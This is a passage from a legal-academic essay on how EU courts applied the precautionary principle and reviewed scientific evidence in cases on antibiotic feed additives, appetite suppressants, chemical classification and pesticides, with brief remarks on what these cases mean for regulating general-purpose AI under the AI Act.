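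Real assessments seldom produce such neat figures. In 1998 the Council expressed its limit as a policy that farmers should not use an antibiotic as a growth promoter if doctors also used it or if it could cause cross-resistance to a drug that doctors used.

### Thin evidence against bacitracin zinc

Very little research existed on bacitracin zinc itself. Even the scientists behind Sweden's request for a ban had concluded that there was too little information to assess its possible health risks. British government reviewers had found no reported link between its use in animals and resistance in human medicine. Dutch experts thought that it clearly produced resistance in livestock, but Alpharma objected that they cited only one publication about it. Alpharma also relied on the microbiologist M.W. Casewell, who said that in more than forty years of use on farms, nobody had shown that a human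 infection resistant to bacitracin zinc came from an animal.

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban by reasoning from antibiotics in general to bacitracin zinc. It found a very broad scientific consensus that resistance was most likely to reach people from antibiotics used in both farming and human medicine. A 1997 World Health Organization meeting, attended by 522 scientists from 42 countries according to the court, had recommended ending such dual use. The court then asked whether anything about bacitracin zinc made it an exception.

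Alpharma argued that feeding bacitracin zinc to animals could not make matters worse because many of the relevant bacteria were naturally resistant to it. The court replied that only some bacteria were naturally resistant, and perhaps not every strain of those. Alpharma also argued that the resistance genes sat on chromosomes, which do not move between bacteria as easily as plasmids, the small loops of DNA that often carry resistance. But when the judges questioned it, Alpharma conceded that chromosomes are mobile to some extent. Its own witness, Professor Olsvik, accepted that a public authority without data on bacitracin zinc could draw conclusions from experiments with the other antibiotics.

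The regulation had overstated the evidence. According to its preamble, using bacitracin zinc in feed would "inevitably" add to the pool of resistance. The court acknowledged that the evidence did not entirely support such a definite statement, but considered it enough that the institutions could reasonably find scientific opinion divided.

This comes close to reversing the burden of proof. Once the Council had good evidence about antibiotics in general, Alpharma had to explain why its product was different, and the shortage of research on that product made this harder. The approach is reasonable when a known mechanism connects the members of a group and most specialists expect them to behave alike, as was true here. It would be much weaker for products that had little in common except a name.

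### What researchers found after the ban

The best evidence that growth promoters cause resistance in animals comes from Denmark, which monitored its livestock before and after its bans. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues tested 856 samples of *Enterococcus faecium*, a common gut bacterium, taken from broiler chickens between 1995 and 2000, and reported the results in *Antimicrobial Agents and Chemotherapy* in 2001. As farmers used more of the growth promoter virginiamycin, the share of samples resistant to it rose from 27.3 per cent in 1995 to 66.2 per cent in 1997. By 2000, two years after Denmark banned the drug, the share had fallen to 33.9 per cent. The study had no control group, and Danish farmers gave up other growth promoters in the same period, but resistance rose and fell with the use of virginiamycin.

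These figures support the Council on the first of the three things that had to happen. They also cast some doubt on the judgments' premise that resistance is "virtually irreversible", which the court used to reject Alpharma's proposal for a gradual phase-out. In Danish chickens, resistance to virginiamycin halved within about three years, though a third of the samples were still resistant.

Evidence that resistance reached people was weaker. In 2001, Clifford McDonald and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on the United States, where farmers still used virginiamycin. They bought 407 chickens from 26 shops in four states and found *E. faecium* resistant to Synercid on 237 of them, or 58 per cent. Only 3 of 334 stool samples from outpatients contained such bacteria, and the resistance in those three was weak. Many people were evidently handling contaminated chicken,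 but few carried the resistant bacteria. This does not show that the risk was negligible, because American doctors had barely begun to use Synercid, and wider use would favour any resistant bacteria that people did carry.

The ban also had drawbacks. Casewell and colleagues argued in the *Journal of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy* in 2003 that it had led to more disease in pigs and poultry, and that vets were treating the sick animals with antibiotics important to human medicine. They accepted that resistant enterococci had become less common in the guts of healthy people. A World Health Organization panel that reviewed the Danish experience at about the same time also found more illness among newly weaned pigs, but reported that total antibiotic use in Danish livestock had fallen by 54 per cent between 1994 and 2001.

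Alpharma had made Casewell's argument in court. The Court of First Instance noted that Swedish farmers faced serious animal health problems for three years after their country's 1986 ban, but then overcame them and used fewer antibiotics overall. The court admitted that Sweden was a favourable case, because its farming was less intensive than that of the large meat producers, and left the choice to the legislature. The EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. None of these studies shows how many patients, if any, the bans saved.

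### Critics of the test

*The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (van Asselt and Vos, 2006) uses the antibiotics case to illustrate a contradiction in what regulators expect of science. Authorities turn to precaution because scientists cannot settle whether a risk is real, and then look to scientists for firm evidence to justify the precaution. The court's wording is open to this criticism. It required the risk to be more than an unverified conjecture, yet a risk that scientists had fully verified would no longer call for precaution.

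The court's definition of risk raises a similar problem because it depends on probability, which sometimes nobody can estimate. In the invented example above, the scientists could give a range of 5 to 20 per cent. If they had been unable to, a limit stated as a probability would have been of little help. In *Wrestling with uncertain risks*, a study of genetically modified organisms, van Asselt and Vos insist on separating such uncertain risks from simple ones that statistics can measure. In *The Precautionary Principle in Times of Intermingled Uncertainty and Risk*, they also propose making information about uncertainty part of the decision. An assessment would then have to set out what scientists do not know and where they disagree, as well as what they have found.

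In practice the court demanded less certainty than its wording suggests. It did not require the institutions to measure the risk of bacitracin zinc, and it accepted that they could act on divided scientific opinion. An assessment that openly described gaps and disagreements would probably have passed. The criticism matters more for authorities that read the judgments cautiously and keep commissioning studies in search of a firm answer.

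Forrester and Hanekamp (2006), in *Precaution, Science and Jurisprudence*, object that science counted for too little. They argue that policymakers show respect for scientific opinion but let policy determine their final assessment of the risk. Forrester was not neutral, having been Pfizer's counsel, but the argument deserves an answer. In Pfizer's case, the institutions reached a different conclusion from the scientific committee they had consulted. In Alpharma's, they used a general policy on dual use to make up for the lack of research on the product.

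The court's defenders reply that the decision was political by nature. Like Leonelli, Segnana (2002) argues in *The Precautionary Principle* that only political bodies can decide whether society should accept an uncertain risk. He adds that the court still made them rely on scientific data that a judge could check. This argument is convincing on the acceptable level of risk, but less so on whether a risk exists, which is a scientific question. There, the outcome depends on how much support "adequately backed up" requires. The bacitracin zinc case suggests that it does not require very much, at least when the harm would be grave and hard to reverse and most specialists recommend action.

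The think tank International Policy Network published a critique accusing the court of ignoring trade-offs between risks. This is unfair to *Alpharma*, where the judges discussed the effects on animal health at some length, though they did not weigh those effects themselves and asked only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate.

### Two later cases on the threshold

Legislation can require stronger evidence than the court did in 2002. In *Fidenato* (C-111/16, 2017), Italian farmers faced prosecution for growing MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised. Italy had banned its cultivation by emergency decree in July 2013. Two months later, the European Food Safety Authority found no new scientific evidence to support emergency measures. The relevant regulation allowed such measures only where it was "evident" that an authorised product was likely to pose a serious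 risk to health or the environment. The Court of Justice held that Italy could not avoid this condition by relying on the precautionary principle alone.

The Court compared this condition with Article 7 of the General Food Law, which allows provisional measures while scientific uncertainty persists. It accepted that the two provisions tolerate different degrees of uncertainty, and attributed this to the full scientific assessment that genetically modified foods undergo before they reach the market. But authorities had also authorised virginiamycin before the Council banned it, so prior authorisation cannot be the whole explanation. The wording of the legislation also mattered, because the feed directive required only "serious reasons" concerning health to reserve an antibiotic for medical use. General-purpose AI models need no authorisation before release, so the Court's reason for a higher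 threshold does not apply to them, although the wording of the AI Act may still set a higher threshold.

*Queisser Pharma* (C-282/15), also decided in 2017, concerned how far the evidence must match the scope of a ban. German legislation prohibited food supplements containing amino acids unless the authorities granted an exemption, and a manufacturer wanted to sell one that contained the amino acid L-histidine. The Court of Justice held that, under the General Food Law, Germany could not ban the whole group on the basis of a risk analysis that covered only some amino acids. It left the German court to check which ones the analysis had covered. It also held that Germany could not limit exemptions to a fixed period once a substance's safety had been established.

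Bacitracin zinc had likewise fallen under a group ban with hardly any research on it specifically. The two rulings are compatible because the evidence about each group was different. The Council had reason to think that resistance developed and spread in much the same way for different antibiotics, and Alpharma's own witness accepted the comparison. Evidence that one amino acid is harmful at high doses is not, by itself, evidence that another is. An authority that restricts a product because of what it knows about similar ones should therefore be able to explain why it expects them to behave alike.

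## When an authority may depart from its scientific advisers

The Council banned the four antibiotics although the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which advised the Commission on feed additives, had not supported a ban on any of them. According to the preamble of *Council Regulation (EC) No 2821/98* (1998), SCAN saw no reason to ban tylosin phosphate or spiramycin, found no immediate danger in virginiamycin, and gave no opinion on bacitracin zinc. In 2002 the Court of First Instance nevertheless upheld the two bans that Pfizer and Alpharma challenged. Later that year it annulled Commission decisions on appetite suppressants, although they had followed the experts' advice. An institution can therefore lawfully reject its advisers' conclusion, and accepting that conclusion does not guarantee that its decision is lawful.

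### What advisers contribute

Expert advice gives officials knowledge they lack. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance held that the information must be reliable and cogent enough for the authority to understand the scientific question and choose a policy "in full knowledge of the facts". The authority, not the experts, chooses the policy. In a passage of *Pfizer* that Segnana quotes, the court explained that the Commission exercises public power under the political control of the European Parliament, whereas SCAN's members had "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities".

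The court required scientific advice to be excellent, independent and transparent. It took these requirements from the Commission's own documents, including the 1997 decision that reorganised the scientific committees. Excellence means expertise in the relevant field, which nobody could show that the expert group in the Munich microscope case had. The court refused to count the work of the Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs, a body of national representatives, as scientific advice. The committee lacked independence and transparency. Its members voted with the same national weights as ministers in the Council, and the court added that even excellent work would have failed the transparency test if the committee did not publish it.

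*Alpharma* gives less guidance on independence from industry. The court mentioned that drug companies had taken part in the 1998 Copenhagen conference on antibiotic resistance, but did not count this against the conference's recommendations. It seems to have seen their participation as a sign of wide consultation.

### When the committee disagrees

The Commission had asked SCAN whether bacteria made resistant by virginiamycin were already a public health risk, and whether they could become one if doctors came to depend on streptogramins, the family of antibiotics that includes virginiamycin, pristinamycin and Synercid. In its opinion of 10 July 1998, SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no "real immediate risk" to public health in Denmark. Denmark had supplied no new evidence that resistance passed from animal bacteria to those in the human gut, and its doctors did not need streptogramins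 because other treatments still worked. SCAN thought a full risk assessment was impossible without figures for how much resistance came from livestock.

The same opinion contained much of the case for a ban. SCAN accepted that resistance genes in animals were a potential risk to people. It worried that hospital infections, particularly in the United States and southern Europe, might make streptogramins a last resort. It reported resistant *E. faecium* in 22 per cent of food from pigs and 54 per cent of food from poultry. The resistant bacteria isolated from these animals also resisted pristinamycin or Synercid. One Dutch farmer and the farmer's poultry carried resistant bacteria with the same genetic fingerprint.

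The Council drew a different conclusion from these findings. It accepted that one farmer's case could not support a general conclusion, but agreed with the Commission that the case was an indication which others might confirm. It also declined to wait for the figures SCAN wanted, which could have taken years. The FDA, the American drugs regulator, announced a risk assessment of virginiamycin shortly after approving Synercid in 1999 but did not release it until November 2004 (FDA, 2004).

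Pfizer argued that the Council could not rely on an opinion whose conclusion it rejected. The court replied that SCAN's role was only advisory and that the Council had based its decision mainly on matters SCAN had analysed. The institutions also had to assess the risk for the whole Community, so the absence of a problem in Danish hospitals was not decisive.

But the court attached a condition, which Segnana considers a safeguard against abuse. An institution that disregards an opinion must explain why and give specific reasons for its own findings by comparison with those in the opinion. Those reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the opinion.

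If a committee reviews forty studies and concludes that an additive does not pass into milk, the Commission cannot reject that conclusion just by saying that consumers are worried or that it disagrees. It could identify a study the committee missed or show that the committee misread its data. It could also accept the committee's findings and explain why a small remaining doubt is enough for a ban, given how serious the harm would be.

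The Council's reasons on virginiamycin were mostly of this last kind. They fill eight recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a regulation's preamble. Most of these report SCAN's findings or its conclusion, and only a few clauses explain why the Council disagreed. That explanation is adequate for a dispute about how much evidence a ban requires, but it would be too brief if the Council had rejected SCAN's findings.

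### When new evidence arrives

Shortly after SCAN's opinion, Denmark submitted a new study to the Standing Committee. Segnana dates the submission to 16 and 17 July 1998, while the regulation dates it to August. The study showed that satA, the gene for resistance to virginiamycin, could move between closely related strains of *E. faecium* in the guts of living rats. SCAN already knew that the gene could move in laboratory cultures. The study did not show how often this happened in animals or whether it happened in people.

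The Council called the study "major fresh evidence". SCAN said only that it brought no new information, perhaps because the committee thought it confirmed what everyone already expected. The court held that this one-line reply was not a scientific opinion, because SCAN had not adopted it under its rules of procedure and had given no reasons that could help the institutions decide. The Standing Committee's discussion of the study did not count as scientific advice either.

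The institutions therefore had no proper advice on the latest study. The legislation did not require them to consult SCAN, but the court held that they could act on complex scientific facts without its opinion "only in exceptional circumstances" and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. It found such circumstances here. With SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments, the institutions were "sufficiently well informed" to take that study into account.

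The ruling is sensible on these facts. The experiment added one result to a subject that SCAN had just reviewed, and a committee should not be able to block a measure by declining to explain itself. The reasoning would be less convincing if a new study contradicted the earlier opinion on a central point, because the opinion would then be a poor guide to interpreting the study.

### When no opinion on the product exists

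The Commission put Sweden's request for a ban on bacitracin zinc and the other antibiotics to the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), but SCAN considered it a matter for the Scientific Steering Committee, which handled multidisciplinary questions. That committee planned to report in mid-1999, but the institutions had to decide by the end of 1998.

The Court of First Instance held that the institutions could not excuse a failure to obtain advice by pointing to organisational difficulties in committees they had set up themselves. The Commission could have given SCAN a deadline and used its accelerated procedure. The Council argued that any such failure was the Commission's alone, but the court held the Council responsible because it had endorsed the Commission's assessment.

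Alpharma also relied on *Angelopharm* (1994), in which the Court of Justice had held that the Commission must consult its cosmetics committee before banning an ingredient. The Court of First Instance distinguished that case because the Court of Justice had been interpreting an ambiguous cosmetics directive, whereas the feed legislation clearly made consultation optional.

The court accepted SCAN's opinions on the other three antibiotics and the reports of international and national bodies in place of an opinion on bacitracin zinc. The institutions could use the national reports but still had to make their own assessment for the Community. The ban therefore depended on comparing bacitracin zinc with other antibiotics. At the hearing, the institutions' experts said that the mechanisms were similar for all the antibiotics, so transfer was highly probable for bacitracin zinc too. Alpharma's experts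 replied that each antibiotic was different and that only tests on bacitracin zinc could give reliable answers. They may have been right as a matter of strict science, but a public authority could still use the comparison, as Professor Olsvik accepted.

The comparison did not help establish how much bacitracin zinc mattered to medicine. The Council hoped that doctors might use it against vancomycin-resistant infections, as Chia and colleagues had suggested. Two conference papers from 1997 and 1998 reported that it did little to clear the resistant bacteria from patients' guts, and it could damage the kidneys if it entered the bloodstream. Swedish and Dutch reviewers still took the possibility seriously, and Alpharma itself had told the Commission in August 1998 that there "may be an indication" of such a role. The court decided that scientists disagreed and that the Council could protect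 the drug for possible future use. An opinion from SCAN would have been valuable here, because an expert committee's job is to sort strong studies from weak ones.

In 1999, after the Council's ban, a British advisory committee on food safety recommended an immediate ban on growth promoters with an equivalent in current or planned medical use. It made an exception for bacitracin zinc, whose medical use it considered rare. It found too little information to justify an immediate ban on that product and recommended close review instead. The report came too late to show that the Council had acted unlawfully, but it suggests that SCAN might have advised against the ban if the Commission had insisted on an answer.

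### When the advice itself is faulty

*Artegodan v Commission* (Court of First Instance, 2002) concerned appetite suppressants such as amfepramone and phentermine. In 1996 the EU's committee on medicines, the CPMP, found that patients lost an average of 2 to 5 kilograms after short treatment but regained weight once they stopped. The drugs also increased the risk of a rare and usually fatal lung disease. The CPMP recommended keeping them on the market with changes to the product information. In 1999 it recommended withdrawing them because they lacked long-term efficacy, and in March 2000 the Commission ordered the Member States to withdraw them.

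Medicines legislation required the Commission to consult the CPMP. The court considered that the Commission could not itself assess whether a medicine worked or caused harm, so a legal defect in the CPMP's opinion made the Commission's decision unlawful too. The court would check that the committee had functioned properly, that its opinion was consistent, and that the opinion established "a comprehensible link" between its findings and conclusions. It would not replace the committee's medical judgement with its own. The CPMP also had to identify the main reports it relied on and explain any significant departure from the companies' experts. The court applied this duty most strictly where the science was uncertain.

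The CPMP had changed its conclusion without any new data on efficacy. The Commission said that doctors now agreed that obesity treatment must produce lasting weight loss. But the court found that the guidelines said to reflect this consensus did not contain the criterion the CPMP had applied. Some passages concerned the treatment of obesity as a whole, in which drugs played a minor part, and others concerned trials of new medicines. In 1996 the CPMP had already said that treatment should aim at maintained weight loss, but it still recommended keeping the drugs on the market.

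The court held that a change of medical consensus could not justify withdrawing an authorisation unless it was based on new data or information. It allowed an exception where an authority acknowledges in detail that its earlier assessment was wrong. These conditions came from the legislation on medicines and do not automatically apply elsewhere. The court also found that the Commission had lacked the power to adopt the decisions, and in 2003 the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal on that ground alone. It therefore did not rule on what the lower court had said about scientific advice.

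The requirement of a comprehensible link also makes sense outside medicine. An official needs no medical training to ask why the same data supported one conclusion in 1996 and the opposite one in 1999. If the experts cannot answer, the authority should not adopt their conclusion.

### Why politicians have the last word

The argument for this division of labour is that officials need scientists to find out what a product may do, but scientific expertise does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear. In a democracy, that decision belongs to those who answer to the public, so experts should inform the authority without binding it. But an authority that could ignore experts at will could also invent risks to suit its policy, so it must justify any departure from their advice in scientific terms.

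One weakness is that experts make value judgements too. The philosopher Hilligardt points out in *Science as Public Service* that scientists often have to make them without democratic control. SCAN made one when it asked for figures before it would make a full risk assessment. Waiting for the figures could spare farmers and Pfizer an unnecessary ban but would expose patients to harm if the risk was real, so whether to wait was not a purely scientific question.

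This strengthens the case for letting the authority depart from an opinion, as long as it can distinguish the experts' findings from their preferences. *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026), published in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, proposes that politicians leave scientific advice independent and that advisers, in return, be open about the values behind it. Such openness goes further than the publication the court required in *Alpharma*.

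The appeal to democracy is weaker for the Commission than for an elected government, since the Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole. It also does not apply to questions of fact, such as whether a gene moves from one bacterium to another. An authority may rely on its democratic responsibility to impose a ban on weaker evidence than the experts would like, but it needs better science to reject their account of what the evidence shows.

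### Judging scientists without being one

The court said in *Artegodan* that the Commission cannot assess a medicine itself, so it is hard to see how the Commission could write reasons that match its experts' scientific level. Part of the answer is that criticising an opinion takes less expertise than producing one. The Commission could see that SCAN had dismissed the rat experiment without explanation, even though it could not have run the experiment itself.

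In *Alpharma*, the court said that officials must obtain enough technical knowledge from the bodies working for them to grasp the full significance of the experts' analysis. Providing that knowledge was the proper role of the Standing Committee, whose members had national experts to help them. The committee could help the institutions understand SCAN's work, but it could not replace SCAN.

An authority that wants a ban can quote the alarming findings in an opinion and leave out the reassuring ones. When the Council banned virginiamycin, it avoided this by setting out SCAN's contrary conclusion and the reasons for it. An authority that omitted its advisers' contrary conclusion and reasons would probably breach the duty to examine the case impartially. If the disagreement is about a calculation or the design of an experiment, officials should put their objection to the committee or obtain a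 second opinion, because they are unlikely to win that argument on their own.

### How exceptional the exception is

In both judgments of 11 September 2002, the court allowed the institutions to act without a proper scientific opinion, even though the rule reserves this for exceptional circumstances and neither case involved an emergency. In *Pfizer*, the circumstances that the court called exceptional amounted to the institutions being well informed, which most authorities would claim to be. In practice, the guarantees of scientific objectivity mattered more than whether the circumstances were exceptional.

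Under those guarantees, discussions among government representatives do not count as scientific advice, and neither a political deadline nor a dispute between committees excuses a failure to obtain it. The material the court accepted in *Alpharma* came from independent committees and large expert meetings, and most of it supported the same conclusion. An authority that relied only on its own staff's reading of the literature would have a much weaker case.

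The more serious problem is that the rule may encourage an authority that expects unwelcome advice not to ask for it. On virginiamycin, the Council had an unfavourable opinion and had to explain in scientific terms why it disagreed. On bacitracin zinc, it had no opinion to answer, although the evidence was weaker. The court criticised the Commission for failing to obtain an opinion but attached no consequence to the failure. Compulsory consultation, as in medicines law, removes this incentive, so it will matter whether the Commission is required to consult the AI Act's scientific panel or only permitted to.

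## How closely the courts check the evidence

The EU courts check whether the evidence supports an institution's decision, even when the institution has consulted the right experts and explained itself fully. They do not replace the institution's scientific judgement with their own. Their test comes from competition law, where the Court of Justice set it out in *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005).

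### The Tetra Laval test

The Commission prohibited a merger between Tetra Laval, the world leader in drinks cartons, and Sidel, a French company that made equipment for plastic bottles. It did so because it predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to make customers buy its bottling equipment, for example through tied sales or loyalty rebates. The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition, and the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in February 2005. Agence Europe (2005) reported that the Court of Justice approved the lower court's explanation of why the Commission's evidence was incomplete and inconsistent, among other things.

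The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but held that judges must still review how it interprets economic information. They check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it contains everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions the Commission drew from it.

A judge can find faults in the Commission's decision to restrict a solvent without deciding whether the solvent causes cancer. Suppose the Commission relied on a study of factory workers. Its decision might report 40 cancers where the researchers counted 14, or leave out a larger study that found no effect. The researchers might never have measured how much solvent the workers breathed in. Or the study might be sound, but the restriction might cover sealed products from which nobody could inhale the solvent.

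The Court considered this review especially necessary for predictions. The Commission's case against the merger depended on chains of cause and effect that were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", so the quality of its evidence mattered more than usual. Precautionary measures also depend on predictions. But the test concerns the quality of the evidence and does not raise the amount of proof the law requires. A careful study with inconclusive results can pass the test and support a precautionary measure, as long as the authority does not present the results as conclusive.

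The Court of Justice soon asked the same questions in an environmental case, *Netherlands v Commission* (2008). The Dutch government wanted stricter limits on soot from diesel vehicles than EU legislation set, and the Commission refused to allow them. The Court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not properly examined air-quality data the government had sent.

### Coal tar pitch

Coal tar pitch is the residue left after distilling coal tar. In 2013 the Commission classified it in the most severe categories of toxicity to aquatic life, and a group of producers and users challenged the classification. The General Court annulled the classification in 2015, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017).

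Pitch is a mixture of many chemicals, and the Commission lacked the data to classify it as a whole, so it used a formula from the legislation. The formula multiplies the concentration of each constituent in the most toxic categories by a factor that rises with the constituent's toxicity, then adds up the results. If the total is at least 25 per cent, the mixture goes into the same category. Pitch scored 14,521 per cent, 581 times the threshold.

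The formula assumes that the constituents dissolve completely in water. The 16 constituents that the Commission counted made up 9.2 per cent of the pitch. But a background document from the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment, which advised the Commission, recorded that at most 0.0014 per cent of pitch dissolves, about 71,000 times less than complete solubility. The Court reasoned that the formula becomes unreliable when the error in its assumption could be larger than the margin by which a substance exceeds the threshold. Here, the assumption could be wrong by a factor of 71,000, while the score exceeded the threshold by a factor of 581. Dividing the score by 71,000 would reduce it to about 0.2 per cent, far below the threshold, although the Court did not do this calculation and did not find pitch harmless.

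The Commission replied that the legislation prescribed the formula and left it no choice. Denmark and Germany agreed. The Court pointed out that no provision prohibited the Commission from considering other factors, and that the legislation referred to "all available data". The international guidance underlying the legislation also warned that complex and poorly soluble substances were hard to classify. The duty of careful examination therefore required the Commission to consider solubility even though the formula did not mention it. An authority that follows a prescribed method may still have to check whether the method works for the particular case.

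The judges did more than review procedure, although the Court said the General Court had focused "exclusively on the procedural question" of whether the Commission had considered all the relevant factors. The Commission had made the scientific argument that toxicity tests on the constituents already took solubility into account, and the Court had to reject that argument to call solubility relevant. But the Court did not decide how much weight solubility deserved, so the Commission could in principle classify pitch the same way again if it explained why the low solubility did not change the result.

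### Titanium dioxide

Manufacturers use titanium dioxide as a white pigment in paint, medicines, food and toys. In 2016 a French health agency proposed classifying it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. In 2019 the Commission adopted that classification for powders with at least 1 per cent of particles no larger than 10 micrometres.

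The committee had relied heavily on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which animals developed lung tumours after inhaling titanium dioxide powder. Manufacturers objected that the animals might have inhaled enough dust to overload their lungs, in which case the tumours would be weak evidence about the effects of titanium dioxide itself. The committee had calculated the overload from the density of individual particles and found it acceptable. But very small particles stick together in clumps with gaps inside, so the same weight takes up more room in the lung. If the committee had underestimated the overload, the study may have been less reliable than it thought.

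In 2022 the General Court annulled the classification for a manifest error in accepting the study. In *Out of balance*, the legal scholars Weimer and Morvillo argued that the court had overstepped the limits of its review and that the judgment was part of a problematic trend since *Pfizer*. Advocate General Ćapeta also thought the court had gone too far. Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025) quotes her remark that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". In her view, the committee knew that the particles clump, and the General Court simply disagreed with the density the committee had chosen. She would have let a court annul such a choice if it was "scientifically impossible".

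The Court of Justice agreed with part of this criticism but upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. It held that the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the density was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025). But the General Court was right that the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account. Fieldfisher reports that nothing in the committee's opinion showed it had considered clumping when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty about clumping did not excuse the omission.

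The Court's distinction is a fine one, since the judges had to accept that clumping might affect the calculation before they could fault the committee for ignoring it. The distinction still matters in practice, because the committee could hardly have used the same figure again if the General Court's finding on density had stood. After the appeal, it can do so if it explains why clumping does not make the figure wrong.

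Ćapeta accepted that the committee's explanation was unclear, but argued that a poor explanation does not prove a failure to consider the point. That is true, but judges usually have only the written record to go on, and the Court of Justice held a poor record against the institution. It had done the same in the Munich case, where nobody could show that the experts were qualified.

The Court also rejected Ćapeta's view that no single study can be decisive when the legislation tells authorities to weigh all the evidence together. A serious fault in the central study can therefore lead the courts to annul a decision even if other evidence supports the same conclusion. Fieldfisher, a law firm that advises industry, welcomed the judgment because authorities must give reasons that courts can meaningfully review. Its approval is unsurprising, since two of the lawyers it names as contacts had represented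 the companies in the pitch case, but the same requirement would apply if an environmental group challenged a lenient decision.

### Pesticides and bees

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides and another insecticide, fipronil, within three months of each other to protect bees. On 17 May 2018 the General Court upheld the restrictions on the neonicotinoids and annulled most of those on fipronil.

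The Commission reviewed the neonicotinoids after several losses of bee colonies and new research. In March 2012 two studies in *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of two of the substances could considerably affect colonies. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a new assessment. In January 2013 EFSA reported high acute risks to bees from certain uses, for example from contaminated dust when farmers sowed treated maize seed, and listed many gaps in the data. In May the Commission banned outdoor use on about 100 crops, with some exceptions, and all use by amateur gardeners.

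Bayer, which made two of the substances, appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). It argued that EFSA had rushed the assessment and should have waited for new guidance on testing. The General Court had accepted that a later assessment would probably have been more complete and might have ruled out some of the risks. The Court of Justice still held that "an exhaustive risk assessment cannot be required" where the science is uncertain, and that the Commission did not have to wait for studies already under way. Bayer's right to comment did not entitle it to extra time for new experiments to fill the gaps.

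Bayer also objected that EFSA had not assessed sprays applied to leaves. The General Court held that the Commission could restrict them if it could reasonably assume that they posed similar risks to the uses EFSA had assessed. The Commission had two explanations of how the insecticide could spread through a sprayed plant. The judges rejected the first, that the insecticide moved downwards from the leaves, because the studies on both sides were weak. They accepted the second, that some spray would fall on the soil, where the roots could absorb it and carry it up into the plant. The Commission needed one of its explanations to be sound, but not both, much as the Council had needed a reason to compare bacitracin zinc with other antibiotics.

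The General Court also checked Bayer's evidence. To show that amateur gardeners used pesticides properly, Bayer cited a survey in which, it claimed, some 80 per cent of people said they read the label always or most of the time. The copy of the survey that Bayer had submitted put the figure at 66 per cent. The other 34 per cent read labels only sometimes or never, and the court relied on this in upholding the ban on amateur use.

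The Court of Justice held that the Commission must first provide "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether a substance still meets the approval criteria. The company must then show that the substance does meet them. The pesticide legislation did not require stronger evidence against products already on the market, unlike the emergency rule on genetically modified maize in *Fidenato*. The Court derived the company's burden of proof from the pesticide legislation, which requires manufacturers to prove safety before approval, so that burden does not automatically apply to products that need no authorisation, such as general-purpose AI models.

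BASF won its case over fipronil because the Commission had breached the precautionary principle by not assessing the consequences of acting compared with those of doing nothing, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced at EU* (2018). The Commission's own Communication of 2000 requires this assessment. The ban on selling seeds treated with fipronil survived, however, because BASF did not sell such seeds and so could not challenge it.

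An assessment of this kind can be very short. For the neonicotinoids, the General Court accepted an annex to an internal note to the responsible Commissioner. The annex summarised an industry study of the likely effects on the economy, jobs and the environment, and stated that the Commission lacked a complete overview of alternative pesticides. Bayer objected that the summary was only four bullet points, but the court held that the Commission did not have to write a formal report or calculate the costs precisely, as long as it had acquainted itself with the likely effects and taken them into account. The court might have upheld the restrictions on fipronil if the Commission had written a similar note. The requirement therefore does little to restrain an authority that has considered the likely effects of its measure, even briefly.

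### Approvals that protect too little

The duty of careful examination also applies when an institution allows a dangerous product. In 2003 the Commission approved paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller that Sweden had banned. Sweden challenged the approval in the Court of First Instance, which annulled it in 2007 (T-229/04).

Researchers had published studies on a possible link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease. The manufacturer's dossier did not deal with them, and the Commission's file contained no assessment of them. A field study had also found that a worker's exposure to paraquat could exceed the acceptable level. The court held that solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is, in principle, enough to refuse approval, even if it does not resolve the scientific uncertainty. The General Court later applied much the same standard against Bayer.

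The errors resemble those in the pitch case, where the Commission also disregarded relevant information. The Court of Justice noted in that case that applying the formula rigidly could underestimate the toxicity of a mixture with few known constituents. A careless examination can lead to an overly lenient approval as easily as to an overly strict ban.

A claim that a measure protects people too little is harder to win when the institution has considered and accepted the risk. In 2008 the Commission relaxed its rules on sheep and goats from flocks with scrapie, a brain disease related to mad cow disease. France argued that this exposed consumers to greater risk, but the General Court dismissed its action in 2011, and the Court of Justice rejected its appeal in 2013. The Commission was entitled to revise the level of risk it accepted.

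The Court of Justice was also reluctant to find fault with legislation in *Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019). *Fact or Fiction?* (Paulini, 2020) describes how several people were prosecuted for damaging weedkillers containing glyphosate in a shop in Ariège, in southern France. They argued that they had acted to protect public health, and relied on necessity and the precautionary principle. The criminal court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide regulation was compatible with that principle. It was concerned that the regulation did not define "active substances" precisely, paid too little attention to the combined effects of chemicals, let manufacturers supply the evidence of safety, and exempted finished products from tests for cancer and long-term toxicity.

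The defendants' challenge to the regulation failed because the Court found nothing that affected its validity. The Court held that the legislature must give the authorities enough information to assess the risks adequately. It accepted that manufacturers could supply the tests, but said that authorities must also consider other reliable research and must not give the manufacturers' studies the most weight in every case. These remarks are useful to someone challenging a particular approval.

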